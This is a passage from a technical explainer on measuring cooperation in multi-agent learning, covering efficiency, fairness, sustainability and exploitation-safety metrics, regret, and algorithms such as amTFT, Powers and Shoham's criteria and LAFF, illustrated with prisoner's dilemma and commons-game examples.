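| Unaffected by adding an option nobody chooses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nobody loses when the options improve | no | yes | no | yes |

None of the four has every property. People usually want a rule that ignores units because nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. With learning agents, the designer chooses the scale of the reward, so a sum of rewards set by two designers may mean very little.

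In the prisoner's dilemma, rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total. If player 1's payoffs are multiplied by ten, mutual cooperation gives a total of 30 + 3 = 33, while player 1 defecting against a cooperating player 2 gives 50 + 0 = 50. By this measure, the efficient outcome is for player 1 to exploit player 2 in every round. Lerer and Peysakhovich train C on summed rewards, which in this rescaled game would favor that outcome and count both players' policies as cooperative. The problem does not arise in Coins or Pong, which are symmetric.

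The normalised efficiency score doesn't solve the problem, because it cancels the unit of reward only when all the agents share it. In the rescaled game, two defectors earn a total of 11, so exploitation scores (50 − 11) / (33 − 11) = 1.77, while mutual cooperation scores 1.

A better method is to normalise each agent's return before averaging, by subtracting what the agent earns under mutual defection and dividing by how much more it earns under mutual cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs, an exploiter then scores (5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 2 and its victim (0 − 1) / (3 − 1) = −0.5. Their average is 0.75, less than the 1 that two cooperators get. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten changes none of these scores.

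An agent can score above 1 on this scale because 1 is what it earns when everyone cooperates, not the most it could earn. In Coins, D scores 1.62 against C, while C scores −0.88 and the pair averages 0.37. A single agent's score above 1 therefore usually indicates exploitation, and it means little without the partner's score.

A whole group can also exceed 1, but for a different reason. C is whatever policy cooperative training produced, and it need not be the best possible one. In the risky version of Pong, for example, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) earned slightly more with its own copy than C did, which gives it a normalised efficiency of 1.10. For the same reason, normalising each agent separately works only if C and D are sensible policies. If C was trained on a sum of rewards in mismatched units, the scale already includes that mismatch.

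### Scoring the game instead of the policy

Two well-known ratios from game theory also compare a group's total with the best possible total, and it is easy to confuse them with an efficiency score. *Packing, Scheduling and Covering Problems in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2011) credits the price of anarchy to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou. Later researchers added the price of stability as a less pessimistic version. For a game with payoffs, they are:

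- Price of anarchy: the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium
- Price of stability: the highest possible total divided by the total in the best Nash equilibrium

Both ratios are at least 1, as *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) points out, and values close to 1 mean that little welfare is lost in equilibrium. If a game has costs instead of payoffs, each ratio is inverted. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) computes the price of anarchy for a set of route-planning games. The highest value is 5, in a game where four travellers have a total cost of 10 in the worst equilibrium but could have had a total of 2.

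In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 6/2 = 3, because the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In the repeated game, the price of stability falls to 1 once two Grim players form an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy stays at 3 because constant defection is still an equilibrium. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (2018) explains that the price of stability applies when we assume players will follow a suggested equilibrium, and the price of anarchy when we don't assume such collaboration.

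Both prices describe the game rather than the policies used to play it. The prisoner's dilemma has the same price of anarchy whether the players use amTFT, always defect or move at random. A pair of learned policies may not be in equilibrium, and in that case *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* calls the ratio to the optimum an "optimization gap". An efficiency score is much more like that gap than like either price.

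The ratios are also fragile in the kinds of games used to test learning agents. *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in capacity allocation game for self-managed networks* (2012) notes that they require all payoffs to have the same sign. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's incentives, but the best total becomes 2, the equilibrium total becomes −2, and the "price" becomes −1. Normalised efficiency avoids this problem because the subtraction cancels out.

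The prices also depend on the welfare function. *Capacitated Network Design Games on a Generalized Fair Allocation Model* (2021) defines each price twice, once for the sum of costs and once for the highest cost any player bears. In the concert game, if we count only equilibria in which nobody randomises, the price of anarchy is 5/4 = 1.25 when welfare is the sum of returns and 2/1 = 2 when it is the lowest return.

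Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that these prices measure how good an outcome is but give little indication of how players might reach it. They instead look for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, giving the rest to others, while cooperation remains every agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, this share is 60% when both players give away the same proportion. A player that exploits a cooperator then keeps 3 of its 5 points, no more than it would have after mutual cooperation. A cooperator facing a defector receives 2 points, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. This share is also a property of the game, but unlike a price of anarchy, it shows what kind of agreement would be enough to make cooperation each player's best choice.

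### Equality, sustainability and peace

A total also hides how a group came by its rewards and who received them. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* therefore adds three measures to U, each averaged over many runs:

- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- Sustainability: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward
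- Peace: P = (NT − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, which here divides the differences between every pair of agents' returns by the group's total return. Sustainability is high if agents keep collecting rewards late in the game. Agents that collect at a steady rate for 1,000 steps score about 500, while those that do so for only the first 500 steps and then find nothing score about 250. Peace is the average number of agents in play at any moment, so it can't exceed N.

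The researchers tried these measures on a commons game. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, but a patch that agents pick bare stays bare until the game restarts. As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam at each other, and here a hit removes the target for 25 steps. Every agent learned independently from its own reward.

At first the agents wandered at random, and their total was already close to its highest level. They then learned to head for dense patches and to stop firing, since firing gained them nothing. Peace rose as a result. After about 900 training episodes, they had become so good at picking apples that their total fell. At the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random. The total recovered from about episode 1,500 and ended slightly above its early level.

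The total recovered because the agents learned that they could get more apples by shooting their rivals, first when apples were scarce and later when there were plenty. With more agents in time-out, fewer were picking, and the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up much lower. Peace fell steadily during the recovery, which rules out the explanation that the agents had overharvested and then learned restraint. The total alone could not rule this out. U was about the same early in training, when the agents were too unskilled to deplete the apples, as it was late in training, when fighting kept enough agents from picking for the apples to regrow.

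The researchers built maps in which walls divided the apples into regions. Equality fell when each region had only one entrance, because a single agent could then keep the others out. On one such map, where one region was richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to do this stayed ahead for the whole of training. When the regions were equally rich, its lead was temporary.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small territory, let the apples there regrow and earned more than any other agent. The others generally depleted the rest of the map. Exclusion can therefore protect a resource while harming the agents that are shut out.

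The researchers also compared the returns of agents that used the beam with those of agents that did not, for every mix of the two. Late in training, agents earned more by using it whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group's total return would have been highest if seven agents had not used the beam and the others had, higher than if all or none had used it.

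Sometimes a group's total reward has to be measured separately from the number of apples it eats. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied a similar game, Harvest, in which agents can fine each other. A fine takes 50 from the target's reward and 1 from that of the agent imposing it, so each fine cancels the reward from 51 apples. Some agents received an extra penalty in training whenever others were earning more than they were. Even one such agent in a group of five learned to police the rest, and the group ate more apples over a longer time. But the number of apples eaten rose much more than the total reward, because fines cancelled a large part of the reward from the apples. A low total can therefore mean either that a group has run out of apples or that it has plenty but loses much of the reward to fines.

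Sustainability can also mislead, because it measures when rewards arrive, not how many there are. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to control groups of ten agents, in some runs with these measures as feedback. In Gathering, the best programs earned a total of 4.59 per step, with a sustainability of 503. A simple learning algorithm earned only 0.77 per step but had a slightly higher sustainability, 508, mainly because its agents failed to pick apples, which left them for later.

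### Where the equality score breaks down

The equality formula comes from the study of incomes, which are rarely negative, but rewards often are. Papers also use different divisors. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a 2022 conference paper that appeared online again in July 2026, uses 2(N − 1), while the commons paper and Gallego use 2N. A few pairs of returns show the effect.

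| Returns of two agents | E with 2N | E with 2(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 and −8 | −3.5 | −8 |
| −10 and 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

With returns of 0 and 10, one agent has everything, which is the greatest inequality possible when returns are non-negative. The 2N version still gives an equality of 0.5. Its lowest value for such returns is 1/N, so the same monopoly scores 0.5 in a pair and 0.1 in a group of ten. Replacing N with N − 1 makes the lowest value 0 for any group size. A reported equality of 0.5 for two agents may therefore mean a complete monopoly or a fairly mild inequality, depending on which divisor the paper uses.

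Neither version works properly when returns can be negative. Returns of 10 and −8 differ by 18 but add up to 2, so the formula divides a large gap by a small total. If the returns were 10 and −10, it would divide by zero. When the total is negative, the sign of the ratio flips, and a pair in which one agent bears all the losses scores above 1, the value for perfect equality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives the range of its measure as 0 to 1, but its agents can fine each other 50 points, and early in training all of its groups had negative returns.

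Such values occur in practice. In Gallego's version of Clean-up, agents lose 1 point for each attempt to clean and 50 for each fine. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote without any feedback had an average equality of −3.06 over fifteen runs, with values from −15.9 to 1.00. The lowest run accounts for about a third of that average. Its score of −15.9 means that the agents' returns differed greatly relative to a total near zero. The same differences around a larger total would have given a much higher score.

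Negative equality scores can be informative when the total is well above zero. Gallego also tested GEPA, a method that improves the instructions given to a language model. Its Clean-up programs had a total of 0.77 per step and an equality of −1.75, which in a group of ten means that two agents differed on average by about six times what the average agent earned. Some agents were evidently losing reward by cleaning the river while others ate the apples.

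The published numbers are harder to interpret when a group's total is negative. In Clean-up, the simple learning algorithm had totals between −0.28 and −0.06. The formula gives at least 1 for any negative total, yet Gallego reports an average equality of 0.20. Unless the totals in that range are averages over several games, the software must handle negative totals differently from the printed formula.

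Reporting the lowest return next to the total avoids most of these problems. The lowest return is in the same units as the rewards, needs no division and works when returns are negative. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) reports it alongside the total and the Gini coefficient. Four agents forage for berries on plots of unequal richness and can throw berries to each other. In some groups, agents received an extra reward for improving the position of the worst-off agent and a penalty for passing up a chance to do so. Well-being was measured as roughly the number of days an agent could survive on its health and its berries. These incentives raised the lowest well-being from 7.18 to 10.82, cut the Gini coefficient from 0.20 to 0.10 and raised the total from 51.5 to 59.8. The number of berries eaten rose slightly, but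 the difference was not statistically significant.

Sharing fairly doesn't have to lower the group's total, and training on the total is not always the best way to increase it. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, two agents learned a version of Clean-up in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. When each agent was trained on the average of both agents' rewards, which amounts to training on the total, the pair got stuck with one agent doing all the cleaning and the other only eating in all ten runs. Agents trained to value both a high return for the partner and an even split shared the cleaning in nine runs out of ten. They spent about the same share of their time cleaning as the first pair, but together earned 0.31 per step instead of 0.18.

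### When agents disagree about a fair split

In the concert game, by contrast, the equal split has a lower total than the unequal one, 4 rather than 5. Lerer and Peysakhovich anticipated the objection that their efficiency measure ignores this trade-off. They call the sum a natural target for symmetric games, but acknowledge that people also care about inequality and social norms. They reply that a designer with other values can train C on a different welfare function and leave the rest of amTFT unchanged.

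Stastny and colleagues made exactly this change. One version of their amTFT agents cooperates by maximising the sum. The other maximises the sum minus a penalty for any gap between the players' recent rewards, so it prefers the equal split. An earlier draft of the work, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs per round in the repeated concert game over 40 training runs:

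| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both prefer equality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both maximise the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both prefer equality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One maximises the sum, the other prefers equality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each version gets the best possible result by its own standard when paired with another agent of the same version, even one from a different training run. When the two versions meet, they get nothing, because one keeps going to hear Bach and the other Stravinsky. Neither is defecting, since nobody gains by going to a concert alone. Both versions would get a perfect efficiency score in self-play, which would not reveal this failure.

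Disagreement can arise even if no designer chose a welfare function. The same draft tested LOLA, a learning method in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what its partner learns. Pairs that had trained together earned (2.69, 1.34) on average, usually by settling on Bach, Stravinsky or alternating between them. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, the average fell by about half, to (1.30, 0.70), because the agents had picked up different conventions by accident. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without trouble because there is only one obvious way to do it.

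A third game, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, combines the two problems. Some coins can be collected only by both players together, and these give one player a larger reward than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. The total reward is highest if the players always collect the joint coins, but an agent that values fairness will sometimes let the less-favoured player take a coin of its own. An amTFT agent that maximises the total may treat this as defection and punish it.

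Stastny and colleagues scored these games by setting the failure of cooperation to 0 and rating each outcome by whichever of the two welfare functions gave it the higher normalised score, so an outcome that is best by either function scores 1. The cross-play score depended heavily on which agent played which role. It was 0.12 with the sum-maximiser as player 1 and the equality-preferring agent as player 2, and 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because each agent insists on the split that favours itself in the first case, but accepts the split that favours its partner in the second.

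Changing the target therefore lets a designer build in a view of fairness, but it doesn't ensure that two designers choose the same one. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that they leave this problem unsolved. Their proof assumes that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and divide the total in the same way. They write that how to choose among different divisions often depends on context.

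To make the agents more flexible, Stastny and colleagues modified amTFT to accept a set of welfare functions instead of one. If the partner appears to follow another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the bargaining Coin Game, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 whenever at least one agent accepted both functions. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

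Flexibility has a cost, though, which the earlier draft shows with a simple protocol. Each agent announces which welfare functions it will accept, and the pair picks at random from those that both accept. The payoffs in the concert game, player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

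Each player does better by insisting than by being flexible if the other is flexible, but worse if the other insists. The payoffs are ranked as in Chicken, where greed is the only reason to defect. Choosing how to settle the concert game therefore creates a temptation to defect that the game itself lacks.

Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose one pair of players is in equilibrium always choosing Bach, and another is in equilibrium always choosing Stravinsky. Now match player 1 from the Bach pair with player 2 from the Stravinsky pair. Player 1 can't earn more than 2, because otherwise the Stravinsky pair's original player 1 could gain by switching to the same policy. Player 2 can't earn more than 1, because otherwise the Bach pair's original player 2 could gain in the same way. Together they earn at most 3, while each original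 pair earns 4 or 5. A policy that did better against the other convention would no longer be in equilibrium with its own, and a partner could exploit it.

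## Safety: how much a policy can lose to others

In this literature, "safety" means protecting an agent from partners that exploit it. It does not mean protecting people from AI. Researchers use the word for three different comparisons:

- The safety score compares what a policy earns against one fixed defector with what a defector would earn in its place.
- The security-level test compares what a policy earns against any partner at all with the most an agent can guarantee itself.
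- Regret compares an agent's total over a whole run with what another way of playing would have earned.

A policy can do well on one of these and very badly on another.

### A policy that one cooperative move can fool

A policy, here called Gullible, cooperates in the first round, then defects until its partner has cooperated once, and cooperates from then on. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, two Gullible players earn 30 each. Against a constant defector, Gullible earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, one point less in total than it would by always defecting. A partner earns 30 by always cooperating with Gullible and 14 by always defecting. Gullible therefore scores 30 for efficiency, −1 for safety and 16 for incentive compatibility (IC), the same as tit-for-tat (TFT).

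But a partner that cooperates once and then always defects earns 3 + 9 × 5 = 48 against Gullible, which earns 3. Against TFT, the same partner earns 16 and TFT earns 11. None of the three formulas includes this partner, so the scores do not distinguish the two policies.

The ten-round game is small enough that we can find each policy's worst partner exactly by working backward from the last round. An agent can guarantee itself 10 points by always defecting, and the last column shows how far below 10 each policy's score can fall.

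| Policy | Safety score | Lowest return against any partner | Shortfall below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| TFT | −1 | 9 | 1 |
| Grim | −1 | 9 | 1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gullible | −1 | 3 | 7 |

For the five standard policies, no partner does more harm than a constant defector, so the safety score happens to be correct. For Gullible, the score misses six of the seven points, and the error grows with the length of the match. Over n rounds, a partner can hold Gullible to 3 points in total, but TFT always earns at least n − 1. TFT earns 0 only when it cooperates and its partner defects. The partner can't do that again until it has cooperated while TFT was defecting, which earns TFT 5.

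A policy's score against one defector therefore does not limit how much it can lose to other partners. Training could produce a policy like Gullible. If an agent meets only constant cooperators and constant defectors in training, a single cooperative move is enough to tell them apart, so the agent has no reason to keep checking.

### The security level

The 10 points in the table are the security level of the game. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, define it for a player i as

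SVᵢ = max over πᵢ of [ min over π₋ᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

where πᵢ is the player's own policy, π₋ᵢ the policies of all the others, and Vᵢ the player's average reward. The player picks the policy whose worst case is best, and the others then do whatever hurts it most. They may even coordinate their random choices.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the security level is 1 per round, which is also what two defectors earn, so the safety score and the security-level test use the same benchmark and differ only in which partners they cover. In other games, such as Chicken with S = 1 and P = 0, the benchmarks differ too. A player in Chicken can guarantee itself 1 per round by cooperating, while two defectors get 0. Always-defect has a safety score of 0, as in every game, but against another defector it earns 1 point per round less than it could have guaranteed itself.

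An agent can fall below its security level even when both agents cooperate to maximize their total reward. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) gives a lopsided version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can guarantee itself 0.3. The largest total, 1.9, comes from an outcome that gives one player 0.1 and the other 1.8. A pair trained on summed rewards would aim for that outcome, leaving the first player 0.2 below its security level. If the players took turns exploiting each other instead, both could average about 0.9.

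### Can the safety score be positive?

Le Gléau and colleagues' safety measure can be positive, although they write that it never is, because defection is dominant in any social dilemma. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Chicken, which their paper also counts as a social dilemma. In Chicken, a player that always cooperates against a defector earns 1 per round instead of the 0 it would get by defecting, so its safety score is +1. In a two-move dilemma, the score can be positive whenever S is greater than P, that is, whenever a player has no fear-based reason to defect.

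In learned games, a positive safety score is weak evidence that an agent does better against defectors than another defector would. In the four-player game Collect, one version of graph-based TFT scored 1.3 ± 0.7 for safety in the circular layout and 0.6 ± 1.7 in pairs, with three runs behind each figure, on a scale where 100 is one point per step.

Small positive safety scores like these come from defectors' mistakes and noise, and the rules of Collect let us work out how much the mistakes could contribute. A perfect defector would never pick up a coin in these layouts, because every coin in its room belongs to someone else and picking one up loses it 1. The trained defectors occasionally did, so groups of them had an efficiency of 2.1 in the circle and 2.5 in pairs instead of 0. Each mistake adds 1 to the group's total, so the four agents lost about 0.5 each in the circle and 0.6 each in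 pairs through their own mistakes. An agent that never picked up a coin would have avoided this loss, so these are also the highest possible true safety scores. The measured 1.3 is higher by roughly its margin of error.

### When D is the wrong yardstick

The safety formula uses the defector D both as the attacker X faces and as the policy whose payoff X has to match. D may be badly suited to either role.

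The attacker D is trained to earn reward, not to harm others. In Coins, it gains the same from a coin of either colour, so it has no reason to prefer its partner's coins, whereas a malicious agent would take those first. In Harvest, a fine takes far more reward from the target than from the sender. A selfish agent would fine others only if doing so increased its own reward, but a malicious one could do it at every opportunity.

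A badly trained D can also make other policies look safer than they are. When two equally fast defectors play Coins, about half the coins each one takes belong to the other. The gains and losses cancel on average, so two defectors earn about 0 however good they are at reaching coins (the trained ones earned 2 each). A slow D therefore hardly changes the benchmark, but it does less damage to a cooperator, so the cooperator's safety score improves even though its policy is the same.

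When agents can either trade or produce everything they need themselves, researchers need one policy for the attacker and another for the benchmark. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the safe policy in such a game is to stop dealing with the partner. That makes refusing to trade the right benchmark. But if D is a policy of refusing, the safety test never includes a cheat, and X can lose nothing to a partner that won't trade with it. If D is instead a policy of cheating, the benchmark is too low. Suppose two cheats lose 2 points each and an agent that refuses to trade gets 0. Cheating then has a safety score of 0, and refusing to trade has a score of 2.

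### The criteria of Powers and Shoham

A guarantee against every possible partner avoids the problem of choosing an attacker. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed such a guarantee as one of three requirements for a learning algorithm in a two-player repeated game. Earlier criteria had restricted how a learner plays, for example by requiring it to settle on a fixed mix of moves. Powers and Shoham wanted to restrict only what it earns. For every margin ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number of rounds T₀ after which the algorithm's average reward satisfies the following conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

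- **Targeted optimality:** Against any opponent from a class chosen in advance, the average is at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is what a best response to that opponent would earn.
- **Compatibility:** Against a copy of itself, the average is at least V_selfPlay − ε. Here V_selfPlay is the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another equilibrium.
- **Safety:** Against any opponent whatever, the average is at least V_security − ε.

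T₀ may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes of the game and the range of its payoffs, so the algorithm can't take unreasonably long to meet the requirement.

TFT meets the safety condition in the prisoner's dilemma because it never averages less than 1 − 1/n. Gullible fails it because a partner can push its average down to 3/n. A policy can also fail by losing a little repeatedly. One example is a policy that punishes each defection with two rounds of defection and then tries cooperating again, as approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) does in more complex games. A constant defector exploits it in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, 34 times in a hundred rounds, so its average approaches 2/3 rather than 1. Lerer and Peysakhovich mention this weakness of amTFT and suggest making each punishment longer than the last. If punishments last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, the same defector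 exploits the policy only 7 times in a hundred rounds, and the average loss approaches zero. The drawback is that a partner that has defected several times has to wait a long time before the policy cooperates again.

Powers and Shoham also built an algorithm that provably meets all three requirements when the target class is "stationary" opponents, which draw every move from the same distribution regardless of what has happened before. It starts with a "bully" policy, which picks whatever earns the highest reward if the opponent adapts to it. After a trial period, it either continues with that policy or switches to a best response. Whenever its average reward falls too far below the security level, it temporarily plays the maximin policy, which guarantees that level. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) describes later algorithms, including Manipulator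 and CMLeS, that use the same fallback.

The fallback requires an agent to know the payoffs and compute its maximin policy, which is easy in a two-by-two game and hard in Pong. It also works only over long runs. In Powers and Shoham's theorem, the required run length T₀ is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of payoffs, so halving the margin ε makes the required run eight times as long. A match of ten rounds or a thousand steps may end before the guarantee applies.

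### Guarded optimality

The compatibility condition is weak in the prisoner's dilemma. If it refers to equilibria of the single-round game, two copies of an algorithm can satisfy it by defecting forever, because mutual defection is that game's only equilibrium. Powers, Shoham and Vu replaced the condition in 2007 with a stronger criterion, guarded optimality, which also covers games with more than two players.

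Guarded optimality divides the players into a group X that uses the algorithm, a group Y of opponents from the target class, and a group Z that may do anything. A set of payoffs for X is "enforceable" if X's members have a joint way of playing that earns them at least those payoffs whatever Z does, and if nobody in X gets less than its security level. An algorithm is guardedly optimal if, for every ε and δ, there is a trial period after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, no enforceable set of payoffs is better for X than the outcome by more than ε. With two players, the criterion reduces to targeted optimality and safety as before, plus a requirement that two copies reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, so defecting for ever no longer qualifies.

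The trial period is needed because some mistakes are permanent. Powers and colleagues imagine two possible opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One is Grim, which cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. The other cooperates until the agent *cooperates* once, and then defects forever. The best reply to the first is to cooperate, which earns 3 points a round, and the best reply to the second is to defect, which earns 5. An agent that doesn't know which one it faces can't make a safe first move, because either move would make one of them defect forever. Guarded optimality therefore compares the agent only with what is still achievable after the trial period, so an agent can meet the criterion even if it has lost its best opportunity by then.

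### Regret, and partners that respond

Regret measures how much an agent loses over a whole run, including its early mistakes. The standard version, external regret, is the total the agent would have earned by repeating the best single move against the partner's actual moves, minus what it did earn. An algorithm has "no regret" if this difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round goes to zero. Any such algorithm is also safe in Powers and Shoham's sense, because the best single move in hindsight always averages at least the security level.

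But external regret treats the partner's moves as fixed, even when they depend on the agent's own. This makes it a poor measure of how well an agent has done against TFT. The last column in the table below instead allows for how the partner would have responded to the agent's alternative play. The best alternative is then to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32.

| Play against TFT for ten rounds | Return | External regret | Regret if the partner responds |
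|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 32 − 30 = 2 |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 − 14 = 0 | 32 − 14 = 18 |

Against tit-for-tat (TFT), always defecting earns less than half as much as cooperating, yet it has no external regret. Powers and colleagues conclude that a no-regret algorithm has to keep defecting against TFT and give up the gains from cooperation. An agent can therefore have an excellent safety guarantee and still do badly with a partner that is willing to cooperate.

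*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the second comparison into a measure called repeated policy regret. It shows that when two TFT players meet, their external regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, but their repeated policy regret does not. It also proves that no algorithm can keep repeated policy regret low without restrictions on memory. If partners can react differently to every possible history, an agent may never learn how much it lost through its first moves, as with the two unforgiving opponents above.

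Limiting partners to the last few rounds does not stop older events from affecting them, because a player can use its own moves as a memory. Grim, for example, needs to look back only one round to keep defecting, because it defects whenever it defected the round before. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of old events to fade. With the last L rounds fixed, changing anything earlier may alter the probability of a move only by a factor that approaches 1 exponentially as L grows. Grim and Gullible fail this condition because a single early move can determine what they do for the rest of the game. Ordinary TFT also fails, because its next move is never random, but a version that makes occasional random mistakes would pass.

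*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) also proves a negative result. In some games with at least three moves per player, there is a finite list of strategies that no agent can always match. Whatever the agent does, it will earn less with some adaptive partner than the best strategy on the list would have earned with that partner.

An agent can meet a more modest target, which is to keep its total reward from falling far below what it could have guaranteed itself. Tossou and colleagues measure this shortfall as safety regret, the sum, over all rounds, of the security level minus the reward the agent received. In the prisoner's dilemma, safety regret never exceeds 1 for TFT but can reach n − 3 for Gullible.

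### Safe and still exploited

An agent can reach its security level in every round and still get much less than its opponent. Powers and Shoham tested their algorithm in a large collection of games, with 200,000 rounds per match, and found that it always gave in to the bully policy. In their version of Chicken, a player that yields to a daring opponent gets 1 and the opponent gets 4. The security level is also 1, so an algorithm that yields still passes the safety test.

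*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) therefore adds a condition about the opponent's incentives. An algorithm is non-exploitable if an opponent gains nothing by keeping it from earning more than a "fair" value. The paper defines fairness by the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels. In its version of Chicken, each player's security level is 0.25. A bully gets 1 and leaves the other player with 0.25, while taking turns is the fair solution and gives each player 0.625.

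A fair deal also has to be enforceable. If player 2 gets u₂ per round from the deal, has a security level of μ₂ and can gain at most r by breaking the deal once, then DiGiovanni and Tewari require

K·u₂ ≥ K·μ₂ + r + ε

where K is the number of rounds that players remember and can spend on punishment. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, this becomes 3K ≥ K + 2 + ε. One round of punishment is therefore not quite enough, while two leave a margin of 2 points.

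Their algorithm, LAFF, contains several sub-algorithms, each suited to a different kind of opponent: one with a fixed policy and a short memory, one that learns a best response, and one that may do anything. LAFF starts with the sub-algorithm that could earn the most and moves down the list when its rewards fall too far short. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces the fair deal. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's regret grows more slowly than the length of the game against all three kinds of opponent, with a different benchmark for each. They also prove that an exploitative opponent's regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, so an opponent that exploits LAFF does worse than it could have.

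This protection works only if the opponent responds to its own reward. If a bully in Chicken is committed to daring, an agent that tries to discourage it by daring as well gets 0, which is less than its security level. Powers and colleagues show that two algorithms guaranteed to reach their security levels against any opponent can never be best responses to each other in repeated Chicken, because a player that knows the other has this guarantee does best by daring in every round. To deter bullies, an agent must therefore risk earning less than its security level for a time, just as TFT risks a point in its first round to invite cooperation.

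### Training an adversary

In games like Coins or Pong, where the worst partner can't be computed by working backward from the last step, a researcher can search for it by training. The policy under test stays fixed while a new partner learns, with the negative of that policy's reward as its own. To estimate the security level, the researcher also trains two agents from scratch, one to maximise its reward and the other to minimise that same reward. The maximising agent's reward minus the tested policy's reward estimates how far the policy can fall below what it could have guaranteed itself.

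This test differs from training a partner for its own gain, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins. In the ten-round game, the two tests find different partners for TFT. The partner that does TFT the most harm defects throughout, leaving TFT with 9 and earning 14. The partner that earns the most cooperates until the last round, leaving TFT with 27 and earning 32. With Gullible, both tests find the same partner, which cooperates once and then defects, because harming Gullible is also the most profitable strategy. That makes Gullible much more dangerous to deploy, since even partners trained only for their own gain would exploit it.

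If a trained adversary brings a policy's return down to 3, the policy's worst-case return is at most 3. If no adversary finds a weakness, the policy may be safe or the training may have failed. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that learners facing D in Coins improved very slowly, because D took the coins so quickly that a beginner had little chance to learn. A policy that grabs coins quickly could look robust for the same reason.

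A fixed policy is also easier to test than an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Powers and colleagues cite an opponent that Chang and Kaelbling designed in 2002 to exploit a family of learners that improve their policies in small steps. An opponent can exploit how such an agent learns as well as how it plays, so searching for opponents that exploit a frozen copy would miss part of the risk.

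## Incentive compatibility: does cooperation pay for the partner?

The incentive compatibility (IC) score takes its name from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests. An auctioneer, for example, may want to sell a painting to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know their own values. Economists call a set of rules incentive compatible if each participant does best by telling the truth or, more generally, by doing what the rules prescribe. The property comes in two strengths:

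- Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility: the truth is a participant's best choice whatever the others do.
- Bayesian incentive compatibility: the truth is a participant's best choice on average, provided the others are truthful too.

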